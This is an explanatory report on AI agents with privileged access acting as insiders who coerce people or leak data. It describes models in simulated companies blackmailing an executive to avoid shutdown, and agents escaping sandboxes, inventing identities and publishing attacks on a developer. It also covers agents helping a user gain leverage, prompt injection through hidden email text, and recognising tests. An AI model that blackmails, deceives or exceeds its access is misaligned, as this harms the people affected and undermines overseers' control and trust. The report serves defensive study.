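# Detecting and Deterring Coercion and Data Leakage by AI Agents with Privileged Access

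## What are privileged access, coercion and data leakage when the insider is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, a file system or a command line. Companies and governments run them inside their own networks to answer staff questions, sort mail, write code and maintain servers. This work often requires privileged access, meaning access that most people in the organisation do not have. An agent can misuse that access, for instance by threatening people (coercion) or by passing confidential information to people who should not see it (data leakage). Security departments have long dealt with both kinds of misuse by human employees, which they call insider threats.

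### How an agent works, and where its access comes from

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one such model plus scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize last week's complaints. The scaffolding sends the model this request, the company's standing instructions for the agent and a list of available tools. The model produces text requesting a mailbox search. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then requests another tool or writes the summary. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) describes agents as working in a continuous loop of planning,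 acting, reflecting and improving. Most agents also have a memory, which consists of the current task's text and often a long-term store of searchable notes.

The scaffolding, not the model, accesses the mailbox. The mail server lets it in because it presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do. If the instructions tell the agent not to open the salary folder but its token allows it to, only the model's compliance prevents the agent from opening the folder.

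Privileged access is permission to read, change or send things that most users of a system cannot. An agent can use an employee's access or have its own. Microsoft's documentation for its business cloud illustrates the difference with a permission called Files.Read.All. A program that holds this permission on behalf of a user called Tom can read only the files Tom can already open. A program that holds a permission of the same name under its own identity, with no user signed in, can read any file in the organisation. Users can often consent to the first kind of permission themselves, but only administrators in two senior roles can approve the second.

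An agent with borrowed access can reach whatever its user can, so an agent working for the chief executive has broad access. Some agents instead get their own user account, with a mailbox, calendar and documents, as a new employee would. Microsoft supports this but advises against putting an agent on a regular staff account, because security rules designed for human sign-ins do not apply correctly to agents.

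### An agent with the company's email and files

A company of a few hundred people might install an agent to answer staff questions, file correspondence and chase overdue work. To avoid granting access piece by piece, the IT department might give the agent its own identity and let it read all staff email and shared files and send messages without anyone's approval. A few Microsoft permissions would be enough. *Azure Active Directory Graph*, a support page from the software vendor Quest, lists the relevant ones: read and write mail in all mailboxes, send mail as any user, and read and write files in all site collections.

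| The agent can | In this company, that covers |
|---|---|
| See | Every message and attachment in every mailbox, including those of the directors, the lawyers and the personnel office; every shared file, among them contracts, salary tables and source code; any password that someone has pasted into either |
| Change | Drafts, folders and stored messages in any mailbox; the contents of shared files; the notes in its own memory |
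| Send | Email to any address inside or outside the company, with files attached, from its own address or in an employee's name |

The agent cannot directly move money or change anyone's permissions. But access to a mailbox can lead to access to other systems, because many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can open such a link has in effect gained another credential.

Reading and sending email require separate permissions. The reference page *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.All* describes a permission to alter or delete email in users' mailboxes that does not include permission to send any. The company could have granted one without the other, but it granted both. In Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*, a script sends email with no user present, and the mail server checks whether an administrator has given the program permission to send. It does not check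 who wanted the message or what it contains.

The company has been careless by official standards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permission. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that organisations often grant agents too much access at the design stage, so the example is plausible. Microsoft now blocks certain organisation-wide privileges for its newer, purpose-built agent identities, but it says an agent can still read one user's mailbox on that user's behalf.

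### Why software can be an insider

In computer security, being an insider depends more on access than on loyalty. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of an office janitor, who is an insider, and a burglar, who is not. The company gave only the janitor a key, so the janitor is the insider even if the burglar knows far more about computers.

Official definitions keep this emphasis but differ on who or what can be an insider. NIST's glossary gives more than one definition of *insider*. One covers "an entity inside the security perimeter" that is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way the grantor did not approve. Another covers "any person with authorized access". The first includes software, since a program is an entity, but the second, read literally, excludes it.

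Under NIST's definition of *insider threat*, an insider may do harm with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. An employee who attaches the wrong file by accident therefore counts, and a company can treat a language model as an insider without first settling whether it can bear malice. An insider is anyone or anything with authorised access that could use it to do harm, knowingly or not, which includes the email-and-files agent from the day the IT department switched it on.

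Someone can also remain an insider after losing access. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* extends the term to people who once had access or who merely know about an organisation's resources. An agent's long-term memory poses the same problem, because notes on what it has read may remain after the company revokes the agent's access token.

Official insider-risk programmes mostly do not yet cover AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from an AI safety organisation that wants government insider-risk programmes to cover AI models, acknowledges that most US frameworks refer to "a person". CISA updated its insider guide in 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees and leaves out agents as insiders.

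### Coercion, leakage and three hard cases

Coercion means pressing a person to meet a demand by threatening harm if they refuse, for instance by threatening to reveal a secret. Data leakage means passing confidential information, intentionally or by mistake, to someone not entitled to it.

Coercion and data leakage can each happen without the other. Suppose an agent writes privately to a director and threatens to expose his affair unless he cancels the plan to replace it, much as models did in simulated companies in the AI developer Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments. This is coercion, but nothing has leaked yet, because the director already knows about the affair and the agent has told nobody else. Apollo Research lists blackmail among the acts that could amount to unauthorised disclosure. That seems right only if the agent carries out the threat or copies it to a third person.

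A warning becomes coercion when the agent controls the harm it describes and makes that harm depend on the other person's answer. Suppose a manager plans to switch the agent off on Friday, and the agent replies that Friday's invoices will then go out late. This may change the manager's mind, but it is not coercion, because the delay follows from the shutdown itself. If the agent has already moved the invoice files to a place where nobody else will find them, the same sentence is a threat. A remark that it would be a pity if the board saw certain messages is also a threat when it comes from an agent that can write to the board, even though it is phrased as a warning. Someone who reads only the message may therefore be unable to tell whether it is coercive.

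**A report to a regulator.** The agent finds what look like falsified safety records and emails them to the regulator without being asked. It has demanded nothing, so there is no coercion. Whether it has leaked anything depends on what the regulator is entitled to receive, so the answer can differ between attachments. The regulator may have a legal right to the safety records but not to the staff medical notes the agent sent with them. Apollo Research quotes US defence rules that apply a similar test, defining an unauthorised disclosure as a transfer of classified or controlled information to "an unauthorized recipient". It also quotes a narrower official usage, in which a leak is a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media. That usage excludes a report to a regulator.

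Even a report that leaks nothing can be misuse as NIST defines it, because the company never approved that use of the agent's access. If the agent first offers to stay silent if the plant manager does it a favour, it has coerced him, even if the report would have been lawful.

**An agent can leak data by quoting a restricted file to a colleague.** Suppose a junior analyst asks why a project has stalled. The agent searches under its own identity, finds a board paper on planned redundancies, and quotes it in a helpful and accurate reply. This is leakage because the analyst had no right to see the paper, even though no data left the company and nobody attacked anything. *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra*, from the IT services firm WWT, traces the fault to the agent's token, which nobody had limited to what the person asking may see.

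If the agent had searched with the analyst's permissions, it would not have opened the board paper. But using the requester's permissions only partly prevents leaks. If a director asks the agent to answer the analyst's email, the system checks the director's permissions, so the reply could include material the analyst is not allowed to see.

The problem is worse when the analyst may see every source but the combined answer is still sensitive. A hiring freeze, a run of meetings with a law firm and a director's travel dates may each be common knowledge, while a summary that combines them reveals a merger. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, asks for public comment on how an organisation should determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user may see the combined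 answer. The definition of leakage does not answer this question either, because it assumes that somebody has decided who may know about the merger, and there is no file about the merger to restrict.

### Error, manipulation and choice

Suppose the company's salary table turns up at an outside address, and the log records a message sent under the agent's identity with a valid token. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that entry.

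The agent may have made an error. For example, someone may have asked it to send the table to Chris in finance, and it picked a Chris who works for a supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list misread intentions as a common risk, particularly when the task is ambiguous, and note that models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible but made-up information.

An outsider may also have manipulated the agent. For example, a stranger's email may have contained a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the salary table. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. It works because the scaffolding puts the stranger's email into the same stream of text as the company's own instructions, and the model can fail to distinguish the two.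 "Outsider" here means anyone without the authority to give that order, who may be an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an employee outside the privileged IT group who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow the deletion, so it deletes the logs. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

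The remaining possibility is that the agent chose to send the table. In this case, nobody asked it to and no hidden text suggested it, but the company had told it to get a pay dispute settled quickly, and it worked out that the union's negotiator would settle faster with the figures. This is called agentic misalignment, which is when an agent deliberately chooses a harmful action that nobody asked for, to reach a goal or protect itself. "Chooses" here means that the model, whether or not it is conscious, arrived at the harmful step itself while working towards a goal, when its input gave it reason to know the step was harmful or forbidden.

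The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearer requests and a check on unfamiliar recipients would have caught the email to the wrong Chris. A filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail might have stopped the stranger's instructions from reaching the agent. Neither remedy does much about the pay dispute, where the agent understood its task and there was no hostile text. That case calls for limits that hold whatever the model decides, and for a person or system to monitor its actions. Narrower access would have helped in all three cases, because the agent could not have sent anyone a salary table it was unable to open.

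Some cases could be either error or choice. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force a reboot. This looks like a mistake about what its operators wanted if nothing in its input indicated that the updates mattered, but like a choice if its instructions required them. NIST's 2026 request instead separates adversarial attacks, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten security. Attacks and backdoors both belong under manipulation, since a backdoor is tampering that took place before the company received the model. The request has no separate group for errors. NIST writes elsewhere of models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", a phrase that covers both the wrong Chris and the pay dispute.

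Human cases raise the same difficulty. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust, whom SecureWorld interviewed about the new CISA guide, divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised ones, which correspond closely to choice, error and manipulation. Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, told the same outlet that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" which of these is behind the action. Investigators of an agent have one advantage, because the scaffolding can keep the full text the model received, and they can search it for a planted instruction. If they find none, they still have to decide between error and choice. Running the agent again may not help, because an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out.

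## How often do AI agents coerce people, in tests and in the world?

In 2025 tests, most leading AI models blackmailed a fictional executive when researchers left them almost no other way to avoid replacement. Some of Anthropic's later models score at or near zero on the same test, though perhaps partly because they recognise it. Outside tests, one public case comes close to coercion by an AI agent, and nobody has proved that the agent acted on its own.

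### The 2025 blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models, including its own Claude models and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company. Alex could read all of the company's email and send messages without approval, much like the email-and-files agent described above. From the emails it learned that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair.

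In one run, Claude Opus 4 told the executive that his wife and the board would receive documentation of the affair if he went ahead with the wipe. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." In another, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a desktop computer using screenshots and a virtual mouse. With seven minutes left before the shutdown, it listed five options: accept the shutdown, threaten Johnson, tell his wife, tell all employees, or ask him to talk. It chose the threat but did not mention the affair, writing only that Johnson had personal considerations that deserved careful thought. In its reasoning, it wrote that this wording kept "plausible deniability".

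To compare all 16 models, Anthropic used a text version with the emails pasted into the prompt. It told the models to think through their next steps, ran each prompt 100 times per model, and classified the results with the help of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The researchers varied two possible triggers. The first was a threat of replacement, in which emails revealed that a new model would take over that day. In versions without this threat, the emails stated clearly that no replacement would happen. The second was a goal conflict, in which the model's instructions told it to serve American interests but the emails showed the company moving towards a global strategy. In versions without this conflict, the model had no assigned goal, and any replacement model shared its priorities.

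| Model (developer) | Blackmail rate with both triggers | Blackmail rate with replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (Anthropic) | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% |
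| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview (OpenAI) | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 0 | about 0 |

No model blackmailed anyone in the control condition, which had neither trigger. Anthropic tested a goal conflict without the other trigger in a different scenario, where models could leak defence blueprints to a competitor.

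The triggers affected models differently. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%.

Some models blackmailed people even when they had no goal to defend, and their reasons are less obvious. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Others doubted that their replacement had the same priorities, or made up a rule that allowed self-preservation. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

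The blackmail rate also leaves out cases where a model leaked Johnson's affair without first making a demand. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed his wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. Both leaks were intended to stop the shutdown.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs with this exact prompt. The experiment did not measure how often agents at work face replacement while holding a damaging secret and seeing no better option, so the 96% rate alone can't be used to estimate how often they would blackmail people. Finding no blackmail in 100 runs also doesn't prove that a model never blackmails, since a model with a true rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20.

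### Was the scenario too contrived?

The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options. They implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that Johnson's likely successors shared his views. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short set of emails, so a model might have treated the affair as a plot detail meant to matter later. A real agent could usually ask someone else for help, and any secret would be scattered among thousands of dull messages.

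Anthropic acknowledges these limits but says it deliberately built the dilemma with only one way out, so that most failures would take the same form and it could compare models. It wanted to know whether safety training reliably prevented such behaviour, and found that the training did not. It did not expect these situations to be common, and said nothing in the work suggested that models blackmail people spontaneously. It also points out that most of the other models blackmailed at high rates too, although it had tuned the prompts only on Claude models.

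Some models may also have suspected a test and behaved as they thought it required. But Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. If the model believed what it wrote, the experiment may have understated the problem. However, as Anthropic cautions, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions.

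The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast, but it is not a reason to dismiss the behaviour. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Some parts of the scenario are also more realistic than others. An agent that reads every mailbox in a company of several hundred people will probably come across embarrassing secrets. A situation with no harmless option is much rarer, although an agent could wrongly conclude that it was in one.

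### How training changed the result

Anthropic later changed its training and described what had worked in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and included no examples of agents using tools. They argue that the model, given a mailbox and a crisis, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

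This explanation partly supports the critics, since it suggests that the models were playing a part. That is not very reassuring, because an agent with access to a real mailbox can still email real people while playing a part.

The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. For the training data, they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

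They then generated better example responses by adding instructions that encouraged the model to think about honesty, rules and human authority, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the AI refused, while many earlier ones had just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

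In another kind of example, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is not under threat and has no tools to misuse. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

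The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The 65% starting rate is higher than 22% because it covers only blackmail, in a different experimental model. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its behaviour.

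Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a difference that a company comparing only their blackmail scores would have missed.

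### What a score of zero leaves open

Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover. They experimented on models whose initial training predated the 2025 study, so that the scenario could not have been in the training data. Later models may well have been trained on descriptions of it, since the study received wide attention.

A model can also recognise a test it has never read about. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. Anthropic withheld the full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. This explanation comes from the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. Anthropic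 reports similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. But 7% is still far below the 79% that Claude Sonnet 4 had shown with both triggers, so most of the improvement probably came from something else. The experiment covered only one model and may not have suppressed all of its awareness of being tested.

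Newer models seem more likely to notice when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or discovering unethical information, both of which feature in the blackmail test.

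For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026), reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

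An outside test of the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often the model cheated on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls the results very tentative, and the test measured cheating rather than coercion. Still, if a model behaves this differently when told about a test, a low blackmail score in an obvious test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

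Recent blackmail rates are scarce for models from other developers. Lynch and colleagues tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI for sabotage, tampering with records, false labelling and leaks to outsiders, but gave no coercion rate for any of them. They also warn against ranking models by these results, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They propose next using fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer. The June 2025 figures still appear to be the latest direct comparison of blackmail across developers, although companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

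In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating is little evidence about blackmail in particular.

### Coercion at a user's request

An agent can also help a person coerce someone else. In one of the 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a user asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to help her persuade a fellow board member, Raj, to vote with her on the finance chief's pay. Gemini began with a reasonable briefing. When she then asked for confidential material about Raj, Gemini searched the files and found a personnel note about an inquiry into his undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. The note prohibited any mention of the matter in governance discussions or to Raj.

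Gemini told the user that she now had "immense leverage" and drafted a message for her to use if Raj did not cooperate. It said anyone else would read the message as a slightly tense note about teamwork, but Raj would understand that she was holding something back and expected his vote.

The researchers call this harmful compliance. It is not agentic misalignment, because the user wanted the leverage and Gemini helped her get it. Nobody had threatened Gemini with replacement or given it a conflicting goal. The scenario needed only an unscrupulous user and a file the agent could open, so it is easier to imagine in an ordinary office than the 2025 blackmail scenario. But this is a single transcript from a deliberate search for failures, and the researchers did not measure how often Gemini or other models would do the same.

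Training that stops a model from blackmailing people to protect itself may not stop it from helping a user blackmail someone. A review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says Mythos 5.1's relative weakness in alignment tests was that it cooperated with misuse and accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who had rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog.

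The agent MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then researched him online and published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) reproduces extracts. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. In a second post, the agent listed among its lessons that research about people can serve as a weapon.

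Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and Shambaugh also thinks the agent wanted to shame him into accepting the code. The article was partly retaliation and partly public pressure, with an implied demand that the project accept the code. Blackmail usually starts with a threat, but here the agent harmed Shambaugh first, and the extracts contain no offer to remove the article if he changed his mind.

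The attack did not get the code accepted. In a follow-up also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later apologised but left the article up.

MJ Rathbun used public information and its own ability to publish, with no privileged access to Shambaugh's accounts or files. Its operator had run it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. Limits on what an agent can read would not have prevented this attack, but requiring a person to approve each post might have.

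### Did the agent act on its own?

The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a social experiment. In the statement, reproduced by The Shamblog, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator supervised it mostly through very short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the article appeared.

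The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

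Some of his evidence suggests only that software, rather than a person, wrote the text. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could have, and their style differed from the operator's. But the operator could still have asked for the article in a single sentence, and the evidence that nobody asked for it is weaker. The agent wrote on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, that it received corrective guidance only after the incident. It also attacked nobody else, while a troll might have gone after more people. But the operator is anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down any role, and could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours in which it submitted the code, published the attack and apologised.

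The operator's messages to the agent would probably settle the question, but no log of them is public. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company has a full record of what the agent did.

If the agent acted alone, the case weakens the defence that AI models coerce people only when they have no alternative. MJ Rathbun faced no shutdown and could have moved on to another project. It did have a strongly worded personality and an obstacle to its goal, so its position was somewhat like the goal conflict in the 2025 experiments. If the operator directed the attack, the case is closer to the one involving Raj, because a person used an agent to pressure someone else.

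### Other incidents in 2026

As of early December 2026, no later case of an AI agent coercing someone outside a simulation appears to be publicly documented, but agents have caused other kinds of harm. Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped from restricted environments and took unauthorised actions, in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, an article on the news site Techdirt. In one, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and impersonated one of its administrators. In another, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to deceive people.

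Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the institute in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations. Inventing a false identity is deception rather than coercion.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of less serious incidents, none of which involves threatening anyone. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool.

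The lack of later cases suggests that public coercion by agents is rare, but it is weaker evidence that private threats are rare. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent published its attack and he wrote about it. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, the agent emailed its threat to one man, who had good reason to keep it secret.

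## How does confidential data leak through an AI agent?

Confidential data leaks through AI agents in four main ways. An agent may make a mistake, follow an outsider's instructions, give data away to reach a goal, or disclose wrongdoing because it judges that to be right. Mistakes and outside manipulation have already exposed real data, but nearly all the evidence of agents choosing to leak data comes from simulations.

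### Error: the Meta incident

In March 2026 an AI agent's bad advice led to a data leak inside Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which first reported the incident, found from internal messages that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which let engineers see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Landymore reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that the exposure lasted almost two hours and that Meta rated it Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

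Accounts differ on who caused the incident. The Information called the agent "rogue", and OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated summary, also blames the agent for acting without approval. Meta put the responsibility on the engineer who followed the agent's advice. In a statement to The Verge, reproduced in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), a spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. A footer had identified the agent's answer as automated.

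Meta also said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026), Meta said that none of the data left the company. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. It adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified contributing problems.

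The two versions describe the same events and differ mainly on which step was at fault. The agent posted an answer it should have shown only to the engineer. An employee then applied that answer without checking it, and the employee's own permissions were enough to expose the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, pointed out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent could cause the breach without privileged access because a person trusted its output. Narrower access for the agent would therefore not have prevented this leak. Requiring approval before it posted might have, but only if the approver had noticed the error.

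### Passwords and screenshots in public

Coding agents have exposed confidential data to the public. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs certain commands, and the developer can tell it not to ask again. The agent then saves the approved command in a settings file. If the command included a password, the file does too, and a developer who publishes the project's files may publish the password with them. A security professional who writes the blog ironPeak published database passwords and other credentials this way. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets across 1,994 code repositories.

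In those cases the developer approved the command and published the file, so the agent was only partly responsible. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case in which an agent contributed more directly. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. Instead, it collected all the computer's environment variables, settings that often include credentials, and exposed live passwords.

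According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), the security company GitGuardian found that AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human developers' changes in 2025. This does not prove that the tools caused the difference, because people who use coding agents may be less experienced or may work on newer projects that need more credentials.

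*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security vendor Glow, describes the largest documented case. It identified over 13,000 internal images that developers at more than 300 organisations had published openly on GitHub. The developers had asked their agents to attach screenshots showing that a visual change worked. GitHub accepts such images through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so many put them in a public repository where the reviewer could see them. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the screenshots included a utility company's billing records.

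Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test project. The agent noted that the project was private and that reviewers would therefore see broken images. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a new public repository. This looks more like an error than a choice to leak, because in its explanation the agent treated privacy only as an obstacle to displaying the images. Arguably, though, knowing that the project was private gave it reason to know that the images were too.

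Agents can also spread a mistake faster than staff would. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Some showed features that were weeks or months from release. Companies were likely to miss the leaks because 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation.

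### Oversharing and contextual integrity

An agent can also leak data while using only tools and files it has permission to use. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. Under this theory, a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

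Suppose an employee tells the personnel office about a back operation to arrange sick leave. The office may tell payroll the dates of the absence. But if an agent mentions the operation when it emails a client to move a meeting, it has leaked the information, even if the company lets it read personnel notes and email clients. Neither permission records that the employee disclosed the operation only to arrange leave.

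This is a particular problem for an agent that reads a whole company's email, because it handles information from many settings. Few messages include instructions about who may be told their contents. The personnel note about Raj did include restrictions, but Gemini ignored them and used the note to help a board member pressure him.

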